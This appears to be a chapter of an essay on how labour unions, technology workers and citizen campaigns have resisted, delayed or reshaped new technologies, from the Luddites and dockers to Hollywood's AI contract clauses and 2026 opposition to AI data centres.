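Unions were illegal in Britain from 1799 to 1824, so workers who objected to a machine often broke it. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this "collective bargaining by riot". From 1811, the Luddites of Nottinghamshire smashed the knitting frames of employers who cut wages or hired untrained workers to make shoddy stockings. They did not object to the frame itself, which knitters had used for two centuries. In Yorkshire, the croppers, who finished woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, attacked machines that did their job.

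Some Nottinghamshire employers raised wages for a while. But Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, the government sent about 12,000 troops, and 17 men were hanged at York in 1813. In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), E. P. Thompson cites a petition in which Yorkshire croppers counted 72 gig mills (a machine they had fought) in 1817, up from 5 in 1806. Only 763 of 3,378 croppers still had full-time work.

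The Swing riots of 1830–32 may have achieved more. Farm labourers earned up to half their winter income by threshing, which meant beating grain out of its husks by hand. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. The labourers demanded higher wages and an end to the machines, and attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 (Caprettini and Voth, *Rage against the Machines*, 2020).

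To test whether the machines had caused the unrest, Caprettini and Voth searched farm surveys and 60 regional newspapers for threshing machines and matched them to 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1 per cent of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 per cent of those without one. But farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the effect, so they also compared parishes with different soils. The early machines were profitable only for wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with less clay had more machines and more riots, although they had no more unrest than other parishes before 1830. By this method, each extra recorded machine led to about 6.5 more riots.

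That figure is probably too high for one actual machine. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had advertised one, so each recorded machine may represent several that the newspapers never mentioned. The simpler correlation between machines and riots was about a third as strong in parishes closer to industrial towns, probably because labourers there could find other work.

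The study provides good evidence that machines caused riots, but it is less clear that riots stopped machines. An earlier working paper, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, claims in its abstract that adoption and patenting slowed for decades where there had been riots, but the published article leaves this out. Hobsbawm and George Rudé, in *Captain Swing* (1969), thought threshing machines did not return on the old scale for years. Many farmers gave them up readily, because a machine saved little when labour was cheap and local taxes supported the men it put out of work. After the riots, judges passed 252 death sentences. The government carried out 19 of them and sent almost 500 people to Australia.

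British newspaper printers delayed the use of computers by refusing to work. By the 1970s, a journalist could have typed a story straight into a computer, but the print unions insisted that their members retype it. The owners of *The Times* shut the paper for almost a year from December 1978 in a dispute over new technology and staffing. When it reopened, printers still did the typing.

In January 1986, about 5,500 workers at Rupert Murdoch's national newspapers went on strike for job guarantees. Murdoch dismissed them and moved production to a computerised plant at Wapping in east London, which he had staffed in secret with help from the electricians' union. Most of his journalists crossed the picket lines. The strike ended after a year with redundancy payments, but the printers did not get their jobs back, and other national newspapers soon adopted the new methods. The printers had kept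 computers out for about a decade, but they lost their bargaining power once Murdoch could print without them.

### A price

In August 1942, James Petrillo, president of the American Federation of Musicians, told his members to stop making records. Radio stations and jukeboxes were playing records where bands had once played live, and Petrillo wanted the record companies to pay for the lost work. Decca settled after 13 months. Columbia and RCA Victor held out until November 1944.

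The record companies agreed to pay between a quarter of a cent and five cents per record into a fund that hired musicians for free concerts. The concerts provided some work but didn't bring back the jobs lost in dance halls and radio studios. The musicians who played on the records got none of this money unless they also played at the concerts, and in 1958 some of them formed a rival union in Los Angeles.

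The best-documented bargain of this kind covered the docks of the US West Coast. Carlsson's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* describes how dockers there often worked in crews of eight, with four men drinking coffee and playing cards while the other four worked. In 1960, their union, the ILWU, agreed to give up rules that allowed practices like this. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let employers use labour-saving machines and stop hiring "unnecessary men". In return, employers would pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million. The fund paid for retirement benefits and guaranteed a minimum weekly income if machines reduced the available work, but not if a recession did.

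*An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (Keesling, 1979) gives figures for general cargo over the next 17 years. The money amounts are not adjusted for inflation, and consumer prices roughly doubled in that time.

| | 1960 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 23.8 million | 12.0 million |
| Tons handled | 19.9 million | 56.5 million |
| Tons per hour | 0.84 | 4.70 |
| Labour cost per hour | $4.13 | $15.53 |
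| Labour cost per ton | $4.94 | $3.31 |

Keesling estimates that employers saved nearly $4.1 billion in labour costs, assuming that each ton would otherwise have taken as many hours as in 1960. The estimate therefore includes savings from shipping containers, which ports without such an agreement also adopted. According to the Oakland Museum of California's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement*, containers reduced the dock labour needed for one ship from 11,088 hours to about 850.

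The men who already had secure jobs did fairly well. Air Freight News quotes Lincoln Fairley, the union's former research director, who wrote in 1979 that they had accepted the machines partly because "it made the work easier". But Carlsson estimates that the industry saved about $200 million by 1966, while workers received only about $29 million, or 15 cents for each dollar saved. More than a third of the members had voted against the deal, and younger men were especially critical.

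The income guarantee covered only "fully registered" men. *Mechanization and Modernization Agreement 1960* notes that partly registered "B" men and casual workers could not claim any of the agreement's benefits. Trade grew so quickly that $13 million was left in the fund in 1966, which the union paid out as bonuses of $1,200 to each full-time docker. The next contract dropped the guarantee, and the union won a new one, of 36 hours' pay a week, only after a 134-day strike in 1971–72.

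The East Coast union fought containers at first. It eventually won a guaranteed annual income for members who lost hours to them, and a tax on containers was still funding this income in New York in 2005, according to *Strife on the Waterfront a Reaction to 1950s Technology* (Levinson, 2012). Containers took over on both coasts, so the unions' different strategies seem to have affected the terms on which containers were introduced more than whether they were adopted.

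British dockers had legal protection from redundancy until 1989. LSE Business Review's *Dockworkers and the introduction of containers in UK shipping* (2017) describes a study by Zouheir El-Sahli and Richard Upward, who followed a sample of workers from 1971 to 2011. Employment on the docks collapsed, but the dockers did no worse than similar unskilled men, who also fared badly, and in 1981 they were more likely than those men to have a job. But their protection also encouraged shipping to move to new ports such as Felixstowe, and the old port districts still had lower employment 40 years later.

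New York's newspaper printers got a better deal than London's. In 1974, an 11-year contract with *The New York Times* and the *Daily News* guaranteed about 1,800 of them jobs until retirement and let the newspapers automate typesetting as they liked. The *Times* set its last page in hot metal in 1978. The guarantee did nothing for young people who might have become printers, because the newspapers no longer needed to replace those who left.

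### Changing how employers use a machine

Norwegian metalworkers wanted a say in the design of computer systems as well as compensation for their effects. In the early 1970s, their union worked with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard to study how planning and control systems would affect its members' jobs. A 1975 national agreement required employers to tell workers about new systems early and in language they could understand, and allowed workers to elect "data shop stewards" to examine the plans.

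Unions in Sweden and Denmark ran similar projects. In the 1980s, the Nordic printers' unions and a group of researchers went further and helped design software for laying out newspaper pages, so that typographers could use their skills on a computer instead of losing the work to it. The project influenced how designers elsewhere consult users, but its software did not become a standard product. A right to information is also of limited use to a local branch that can't afford to hire anyone to interpret it.

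German law gives stronger rights to works councils, which employees elect to represent them at their workplace. An employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that could monitor workers' behaviour or performance. The courts interpret this requirement broadly, so it covers a lot of ordinary software. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. Since 2021, councils that have to assess AI have also had the right to an outside expert, paid for by the employer.

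A works council can use these rights to obtain training or a promise that managers won't use the data to discipline anyone, but it generally can't forbid an investment. In January 2024, a Hamburg labour court rejected a council's attempt to stop a company from letting employees use ChatGPT through their own accounts. The employer couldn't see employees' activity in those accounts, so the council's right to negotiate over monitoring did not apply.

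### Fewer machines or different ones

Economists have a reason to expect unions to reduce investment. Once a company has paid for a machine, its union can threaten a strike to get a share of the profits. A company that expects this may not buy the machine.

In *Do Unions Affect Innovation?*, Bradley, Kim and Tian (2017) compared US companies whose workers had narrowly voted for a union with those whose workers had narrowly voted against one. Three years later, a union win had reduced the number of patents by 8.7 per cent and their quality, measured by citations, by 12.5 per cent. But patents measure what a company invents rather than which machines it uses. The results of close votes are also not entirely random, since both sides can challenge individual ballots.

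European research mostly examines whether workplaces use the machines. Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2021), in *Robots, Digitalization, and Worker Voice*, used a survey of more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 countries and found that those with employee representatives were more likely to use robots. They controlled for other differences between workplaces but don't claim that representation led to the greater use of robots.

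Genz, Bellmann and Matthes found in *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?* (2019) that German workplaces with a works council generally had less digital technology. The pattern reversed where many employees did physically demanding work. This suggests that councils may welcome technology that reduces physical strain on workers but resist other digital technology.

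The most direct evidence comes from *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2024), which followed German workplaces as they adopted robots. Existing workers were less likely to leave if their workplace had a works council. Workplaces with councils also used better robots, though not more of them, spent more on training and had faster productivity growth afterwards. In Germany, then, councils seem to lead to different technology rather than less of it. However, companies with councils may also be better run for other reasons, which this kind of study can't completely rule out.

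Protecting existing workers can shift the losses to people who don't have jobs yet. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), by Dauth and co-authors, found that German manufacturing workers were no more likely to lose their jobs between 1994 and 2014 if their industry adopted robots. Manufacturing employment fell because companies hired fewer young people, although growth in services made up for the loss. *Robots and Unions* (2023), a study of 28 rich democracies by Haapanala, Marx and Parolin, found that as robots spread, industrial employment of young and less educated workers fell further in countries with stronger unions.

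### Hollywood's AI clauses

In 2023, the Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, for 118, with AI among the main issues for both. The writers' new contract restricts AI without banning it. Studios can't treat AI-generated text as literary or source material, which they could otherwise use to reduce a writer's pay and credit. They also can't require writers to use AI, and they must tell writers if any material they give them was AI-generated. The two sides didn't agree on whether studios could use scripts to train AI, so the guild kept the right to challenge this (DLA Piper, 2023).

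The 2026 contract keeps these protections but adds little. According to the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*, a company must notify the guild if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system, and the guild can ask to discuss payment, but the company does not have to agree to pay. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the summary "fairly light" on AI. The guild's main aim that year was to rescue its health fund, which was short of money partly because the industry had fewer jobs.

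The actors won more in 2026. Their contract distinguishes digital replicas, which imitate a real performer, from "synthetics", which look human but are not recognisable as any real person. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) compares several clauses with those in the previous contract.

| Use of AI | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
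|---|---|---|
| Dubbing an actor into another language with a replica | No extra consent | Consent, for films that start shooting from July 2027 |
| Using a replica that the producer didn't create | Consent, with pay open to negotiation | At least the minimum daily rate, plus residuals where a live actor would get them |
| Using a synthetic in a human role | Notify the union and bargain | As before, but producers also say they don't intend to unless it brings "significant additional value" |

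The union planned to ask for a "Tilly Tax", named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. A producer who used a synthetic performer would have paid the union as much as a human actor would have cost. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, the studios refused to accept a charge on something they had not yet done. Instead, a producer has to show that the synthetic performer adds significant value even compared with a replica of a real actor, and the union can seek damages that exceed an actor's pay. Nobody defined "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, thinks that this uncertainty will deter producers, as will a dispute process that he expects to take about a month. There is no way to know whether he is right until an arbitrator rules on a case.

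Under another new clause, studios can't use an actor's replica during a strike if they would normally need the actor's consent and the actor could refuse to work. This protects the union's leverage, because a strike is much less effective if studios can keep filming with replicas of the strikers.

The clause on AI training has a large gap because producers have to notify the actors' union only if they are paid to license performances to an unaffiliated company for training a publicly available AI system. A studio that trains its own private system would not have to notify the union. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reports strong support for the deal, and neither union went on strike in 2026.

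### The East Coast ports

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) had more leverage. In October 2024, it stopped container traffic on the East and Gulf Coasts for three days, and it threatened another strike in January over automation. Donald Trump, then president-elect, publicly supported the union. Fortune (2025) reports that members approved the resulting contract by nearly 99 per cent. It raises pay by 62 per cent over six years, taking top hourly pay from $39 to $63.

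The contract, which the employers' alliance USMX has published, is weaker on automation than it first appears. It prohibits "fully-automated" terminals and equipment until September 2030, but defines these as "devoid of human interaction". Employers can still install stacking cranes that a worker controls remotely with help from software. Employers must provide at least one operator per crane only while the cranes are serving ships and trucks at the same time. At other times, the number depends on negotiation. But the contract completely prohibits remote control of the cranes that unload ships, and the use of AI for clerical work.

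FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval* reports that a union leader told members that new technology would require mutual consent and wouldn't reduce staffing or hours. But if the two sides can't agree, an arbitrator decides, so the union can't veto a machine. It can delay one, because the deadlines add up to about seven months, plus the hearing.

Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, written before the contract was public, reported that the union had won an extra job for every semi-automated crane, including those already in use. But the published contract leaves staffing on existing cranes unchanged.

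The union can request an audit of any new technology. A terminal that breaks the rules has to pay $10,000 a day into a fund for the workers. A big terminal could probably afford that, even at $3.65 million a year. But the union may also stop work if the terminal refuses to admit the violation, which is a more serious threat than the fine.

The West Coast dockers agreed to automation much earlier. According to the Pacific Maritime Association (2025), which represents the employers, their contract has allowed robotic terminals since 2008 in exchange for other benefits. In the contract, both sides accept that such terminals will replace some workers. The union gets the job of maintaining the machines, and registered dockers who can't find full-time work are guaranteed weekly pay. The association cites a study in which paid hours grew more than twice as much at automated terminals in Southern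 California as at the others between 2015 and 2021. In a study for the union, the Economic Roundtable, a research group, estimated that automation at two terminals had eliminated 572 full-time jobs a year in 2020 and 2021. Both findings can be true if the automated terminals attracted more cargo but needed fewer workers for each container.

### Enforcing an AI clause

The clearest evidence that an AI clause can be enforced comes from the news site Politico. Its union contract requires 60 days' notice and negotiation before the company introduces AI that would substantially change jobs or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering must also meet the newsroom's ethical standards and have human oversight.

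In 2024, Politico published unedited AI summaries of the Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate. It also sold subscribers a tool that wrote reports based on its journalists' work. NewsGuild, the journalists' union, reports in *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) that an arbitrator ruled both had broken the union contract. The summaries contained uncorrected factual errors, and the reports had "glaring errors". Politico later agreed to stop using both tools, according to *Politico agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

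The union filed its first grievance in August 2024, and the ruling came in November 2025, a year after the election that the summaries covered. A clause like this can remove a permanent product, but enforcing it takes too long to stop a short experiment. The clause also worked partly because anyone could see the summaries on Politico's home page, but a writer may never find out that a studio used a chatbot to draft notes on her script.

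### Union campaigns for state laws

A contract covers only the employers that sign it, so unions have also asked state legislatures for rules on AI. They have had more success with narrow bills than broad ones. In 2024, California passed a law, with SAG-AFTRA's support, that voids some contracts for digital replicas if they don't describe how the replica will be used and neither a lawyer nor a union represented the performer. In December 2025, Governor Hochul of New York signed another law the union backed. It has required advertisers to disclose synthetic performers since June 2026.

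Unions in California got bills through the legislature that would have cost a wider range of employers money, but the governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed them. The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, persuaded legislators to pass a bill requiring a human in heavy driverless trucks. Newsom vetoed it in 2023 and a similar bill in 2024. In 2025, he vetoed the "No Robo Bosses Act", a union-sponsored bill to stop employers from relying only on software to discipline or dismiss people.

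### Protests by technology workers

Employees of AI companies could in principle do more about AI than dockers or actors, because they build it. In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons.

This was a success within Google, but the Pentagon continued Project Maven with other companies. In February 2025, Google also removed the commitment on weapons from its AI principles, along with one against surveillance that violates international norms. Employees had no contract that prevented this and no arbitrator to appeal to.

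Companies have also become less tolerant of protest. Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins in April 2024 over Project Nimbus, its cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. Microsoft dismissed employees who occupied an executive's office in August 2025 to protest the company's work for Israel. The next month, Microsoft stopped providing some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. The protests may have contributed to that decision, but the newspaper's evidence was the more direct cause.

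In February 2026, while the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their employers to keep the same limits. Within days, OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon and said the agreement included such limits. In September 2026, one Anthropic researcher's resignation drew public attention that got senators talking about AI risk, but it did not stop any work.

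OpenAI's staff showed their leverage in November 2023, when more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The company could not function without them, and Altman was back within five days. But the staff used their leverage to defeat a board whose legal duty was to humanity rather than to investors. A sale of employees' shares was planned for shortly afterwards, and employees who own part of a company have a financial reason not to slow it down.

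### Why unions are a poor fit for risks to everyone

About 6 per cent of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union, and few of them work at AI companies. The Alphabet Workers Union has organised a small minority of Google's staff and can't bargain for the rest. It could offer the selective incentives that Olson described, such as legal help, but highly paid engineers may not feel they need them.

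Employers can also move the work. Shipping went to Felixstowe, Murdoch moved his newspapers to Wapping, and a studio can film in a country where the actors' contract doesn't apply. An AI company could probably move a research team more easily than a port operator could move a port, although many of its best researchers might refuse to go.

Even a strong union has little reason to bargain over risks that mostly affect people outside it. Dockers may reject a safe crane that would put them out of work, while programmers may welcome a dangerous AI system that makes their jobs easier. Once an employer pays enough to satisfy the union, neither side has to consider anyone else. American labour law reinforces this because it generally requires employers to bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, but not over what they sell.

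Workers' interests sometimes overlap with the public's. Politico's journalists protected readers from errors when they defended their own contract. Employees of an AI company could similarly demand the right to report a dangerous system or refuse to work on it, and strike if managers punished anyone for doing so. This would protect their jobs and might also protect the public.

But automation can weaken the threat of a strike. Labor Notes reports that port employers want machines partly to make strikes less effective, and the actors needed a clause to stop studios from replacing strikers with digital replicas of them. Researchers at AI companies will also lose bargaining power if AI takes over more of their work, because a strike would do less to slow the research.

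## What campaigns have done to technologies

Most citizens lack a docker's power to stop work, so to hold back a technology they have to influence someone else's decision. This might be a council's decision about land, a court's ruling on a permit, a supermarket's choice of what to stock or a government's choice of which weapons to keep. Campaigners have won decisions of each kind, but usually when high costs, an accident or a government's own interests also favoured them.

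### Blocking a site

In February 1975, builders began clearing land for a nuclear power station near Wyhl, a village in a wine-growing part of south-west Germany. Local people occupied the site because they feared radiation and thought steam from the cooling towers would block sunlight from their vines. Police removed them, but within days a crowd of about 28,000 took the site back, and some of them stayed for months. A court soon halted construction and judges disagreed about the plant for years. The state government eventually abandoned the project, and the land is now a nature reserve.

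Germans were also using less electricity than planners had expected. In 1983 the premier said the state would not need the plant for another ten years. The protesters may therefore have won mainly by delaying the plant until the case for it had weakened. German utilities later opened reactors elsewhere.

French protesters achieved much less. In 1977, tens of thousands marched against a reactor at Creys-Malville and a police grenade killed one of them, but construction continued. The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared France with Sweden, the United States and West Germany in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986). He argued that the French state planned its reactors centrally and gave opponents few chances to intervene in parliament or the courts. That would explain why equally determined movements had different results, though France also had little domestic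 coal or oil, so its government had a stronger reason to build reactors.

### Raising the cost

Opponents who can't occupy a site can still make a project more expensive. In the 1960s, an electricity company on Long Island, New York, planned a nuclear plant at Shoreham for about $75 million. Residents fought it through years of permit hearings. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, federal regulators required plants to have an emergency plan. In 1983 the county government decided that nobody could evacuate Long Island safely and refused to take part in any plan for Shoreham. The company finished the plant anyway, for more than $5 billion, and ran a few low-power tests. It closed the plant in 1989 without ever selling electricity from it, and its customers paid most of the cost.

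The residents caused only some of this cost. State regulators blamed the company's mismanagement for more than $1 billion of it. Across the country, reactor orders had collapsed in the mid-1970s, well before Three Mile Island, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly and interest rates had risen.

High interest rates also made the protests more effective. A company that has borrowed $2 billion at 12 per cent pays $240 million in interest for each year of delay, whereas at 4 per cent it would pay $80 million. Since delays and high interest rates each made the other more costly, there is no correct way to divide the cost of a delay between the protesters and the lenders.

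### Turning buyers away

European campaigners against genetically modified (GM) food pressured supermarkets. When American GM soya began to arrive in 1996, few shoppers had an opinion about it. In 1998, the British chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-brand food and advertised the fact. Its rivals did not want to look less safe, and most had followed by the end of 1999. In *Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010), Rachel Schurman and William Munro explain how this competition helped the activists, who needed to persuade a handful of companies rather than millions of shoppers. The companies could still buy non-GM soya, so they gave up little by agreeing.

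Governments then joined the opposition to GM crops. The European Union approved no new GM crops or foods between October 1998 and May 2004, although it had passed no law against them. Instead, five countries announced in June 1999 that they would block approvals until there were stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The World Trade Organization later ruled that the EU had caused undue delay, but by then the market had disappeared. European farmers still grow only one GM crop on a significant scale, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

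Mad cow disease helped the campaign a great deal. In March 1996, British ministers admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from beef that officials had called safe, and many Europeans stopped believing official assurances about food. Commercial interests may also have helped. The economists Gregory Graff and David Zilberman have argued that European chemical companies had reason to welcome restrictions on biotechnology because they were behind their American rivals in the field.

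Europe also kept importing huge quantities of GM soya for animal feed. Meat from animals raised on it doesn't need a GM label, so shoppers can't tell what the animals ate and supermarkets risk little by selling it.

### Making a weapon disreputable

In the 1950s, American and Soviet nuclear tests spread radioactive fallout around the world. Scientists and volunteers in St Louis collected children's milk teeth and found rising levels of radioactive strontium in them. Campaigns such as this led people to see the tests as a threat to their own families, and in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the air, under water and in space.

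Both superpowers had other reasons to sign. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened them the year before, and they wanted to make it harder for more countries to get the bomb. The treaty also let them keep testing underground, and the United States carried out most of its roughly 1,000 tests after signing it. The public had mainly feared fallout, so much of the pressure for a complete ban disappeared once the fallout stopped.

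The Freeze movement of the early 1980s asked both superpowers to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution the next year. Neither government agreed to a freeze, but President Reagan's language became less hostile, and in 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the peace movement much of the credit, while others credit Gorbachev's reforms or Reagan's military build-up. In *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), Jeffrey Knopf makes the narrower claim that public pressure helped push American governments into arms talks, which is more plausible than the claim that protesters determined what the talks produced.

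The campaign against landmines won a treaty banning them. Six organisations started the campaign in 1992 and used testimony from doctors and survivors to present mines as a weapon that mostly maims civilians. Canada's foreign minister then invited willing governments to write a treaty outside the usual UN talks, where any country could block an agreement. 122 states signed it in December 1997. They and later members have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines.

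The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. A 1996 study for the Red Cross had found little evidence that mines decided battles, so many of the countries that did join gave up a weapon they hardly needed. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced that they were leaving the treaty because of the danger from Russia.

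### City bans on facial recognition

In May 2019, after a campaign by civil liberties groups, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own agencies from using facial recognition. More than a dozen other cities followed. Researchers had found that some systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. After police killed George Floyd in 2020, Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to police forces.

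Several places soon loosened their bans on police use of facial recognition. New Orleans banned it in December 2020 and allowed it again for violent crimes in July 2022. Virginia effectively banned local police from using it in 2021 and relaxed the ban a year later. Murders had risen sharply, which made voters and officials more willing to trust the police with new tools. Where a ban survived, officers could get round it. *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that police in San Francisco had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them.

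A council can reverse a ban like this with one vote, but it is hard to restart a nuclear plant that its owner has dismantled or rebuild a market that seed companies have left. Campaigns against software may therefore have to win the same argument repeatedly.

### Measuring the effect of a protest

Case histories can't show what would have happened without the campaign. People tend to protest when opinion is already changing, so a later change in votes or laws might have come anyway. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used the weather to deal with this problem. The conservative Tea Party movement held more than 500 rallies on 15 April 2009, the deadline for American tax returns, and between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended.

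Fewer people go to a rally in the rain. Madestam and colleagues compared places that had the same chance of rain at that time of year, some of which were dry on the day of the rallies and some wet. If rain affected later politics only by keeping protesters at home, any later political difference between the wet and dry places must come from the size of the rallies.

By this method, protests by an extra 0.1 per cent of the population raised the Republican share of the vote in the 2010 midterm elections by 1.9 percentage points. In a district of 700,000 people with 200,000 voters, 700 more protesters would mean about 3,800 more Republican votes. Members of Congress also voted more conservatively after large rallies in their districts. The effects stayed local and did not fade, which suggests that the rallies worked by introducing people to one another, who then formed local groups, rather than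 by informing politicians of what voters already thought.

Jonathan Mellon argues in *Rain, Rain, Go Away* (2024) that rain can affect many things besides attendance. It might also have reduced press coverage, or made the rally so unpleasant that those who came never returned. Madestam and colleagues looked for similar apparent effects of rain on other dates between 1980 and 2008 and found none as large. This makes coincidence unlikely, but it doesn't show that the rain changed only the number of protesters.

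A march about AI would probably have less effect than the Tea Party rallies did. The Tea Party wanted to move policy to the right, so its new supporters knew which party to vote for, while many voters agree with neither party on AI. The rallies were also the movement's first large national event, held 18 months before an election. A movement that already has local groups may gain less from another march.

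Later research covers many more protests and is less encouraging. In *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, Gethin and Pons (2024) used a database of almost every American protest from 2017 to 2022 and identified 14 waves, on subjects including guns, immigration, the environment and women's rights. They looked at how opinion changed around the time of each wave and compared places with larger and smaller protests. The protests produced a lot of internet activity but had minimal effects on almost everything else.

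The exception was the wave of Black Lives Matter protests after George Floyd's death, which increased support for the Democrats and led legislators to do more on racial issues. Gethin and Pons think it worked because it was more disruptive than an orderly march. But it was also enormous and followed a killing that millions of people had watched on video, so this case alone can't show that disruption was the reason. Gethin and Pons also found that protests generally caused a backlash only if they became violent.

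Studies of disruptive protest have had mixed results. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg and colleagues found that people who read about extreme tactics, such as blocking a motorway, felt less sympathy for the movement. But Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the same Britons before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway in 2022. They reported in 2024 that support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, had risen from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. The survey had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard of the protest, so something else that month might explain the small rise. Both findings could still be true, because a radical group could make itself unpopular while helping a moderate one.

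### Opposition to data centres

The largest campaign against any part of the AI industry is against data centres. *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (Change Research, 2026) reports that support among American voters for building data centres in their area fell from 51 per cent in March 2025 to about 25 per cent in April 2026, while opposition rose from 26 to 65 per cent. In a March 2026 Gallup survey about AI data centres, seven in ten people opposed having one locally, and 48 per cent of all respondents were strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (Washington Examiner) reports that 53 per cent opposed a local nuclear plant in the same survey, and that opposition to nuclear plants had peaked at 63 per cent.

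Opponents of data centres mostly object to their effects on the surrounding area. Half of the opponents surveyed for Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026) mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy, and about a fifth mentioned the local quality of life. The share of people who thought data centres were mostly bad for life nearby rose from 30 per cent in January to 49 per cent in August (Kennedy, *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative*, 2026).

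Opposition to data centres has grown without a similar change in opinions of AI itself. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 61 per cent of respondents opposed a local data centre. Heavy users of AI were much more hopeful about it than non-users, but they were nearly as likely to oppose a local data centre (60 per cent, compared with 64 per cent of non-users).

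Residents have stopped or delayed many data center projects. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* covered about two years of opposition. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 affected projects worth about $130 billion in three months, and Fortune (2026) reports that active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 over the same quarter. The pace slowed in the second quarter, to 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

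These totals exaggerate what opponents have prevented, because they combine cancelled projects with delayed ones. Of the first $64 billion, opponents had blocked only $18 billion. A developer may also build a cancelled project somewhere else. Data Center Watch sells detailed versions of its reports to people who want to know about political risk, so it has some reason to make that risk look large.

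Local governments have passed temporary bans on data centres, usually for a year. Hunter (2026), in *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy*, reports that more than 300 were in force across 45 states by early November. Researchers counted 73 new ones in June but 28 in September. Some places acted before there was a specific proposal to build there. For example, Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes an Arkansas county that banned data centres until 2031 because it was short of water.

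Voters took the restrictive side in all but one of November's 41 local ballot measures on data centres (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Some towns there banned data centres outright, and others banned only those using more than 25 megawatts. Some measures elsewhere were only advisory. The issue had already reached the ballot in these places, so the results don't show how the whole country would vote.

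State governments have been more cautious. Maine's legislature approved a data center moratorium, but the governor vetoed it. In July 2026 New York became the first state to impose one, on data centers that need more than 50 megawatts (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). It lasts up to a year. Permit applications that officials had already accepted as complete are exempt (NationofChange, *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home*, 2026). *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) describes a stricter bill that was on its way to the governor in December. Oregon's governor also asked regulators to pause permits (DCD, *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*).

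Texas is an example of a pause that had little effect. Governor Greg Abbott announced a moratorium on data centres before the midterms, but an automated system kept issuing construction permits for a month. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised her own moratorium and predicted that he would lift his after the election. *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition* (Hawking, 2026) reports that he did so within weeks, which left developers about two months to get permits before Hinojosa took office. One of the first projects approved was a $24 billion data centre for SpaceX.

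Uko (2026) reports in *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* that spending on data centres was still rising despite the opposition. Local campaigns have changed where companies can build, how long building takes and probably what companies have to offer the neighbours. Nobody has shown that these campaigns have slowed the development of more capable AI, and a council worried about its water supply has no reason to ask how a company tests its models.

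These campaigns are still good evidence against the idea that people are too apathetic to act on anything connected with AI. A resident who objects to a data centre knows what it might do to her electricity bill, which council will decide and when the hearing is, while someone who worries about losing control of AI has no equivalent information.

### Calls for a pause

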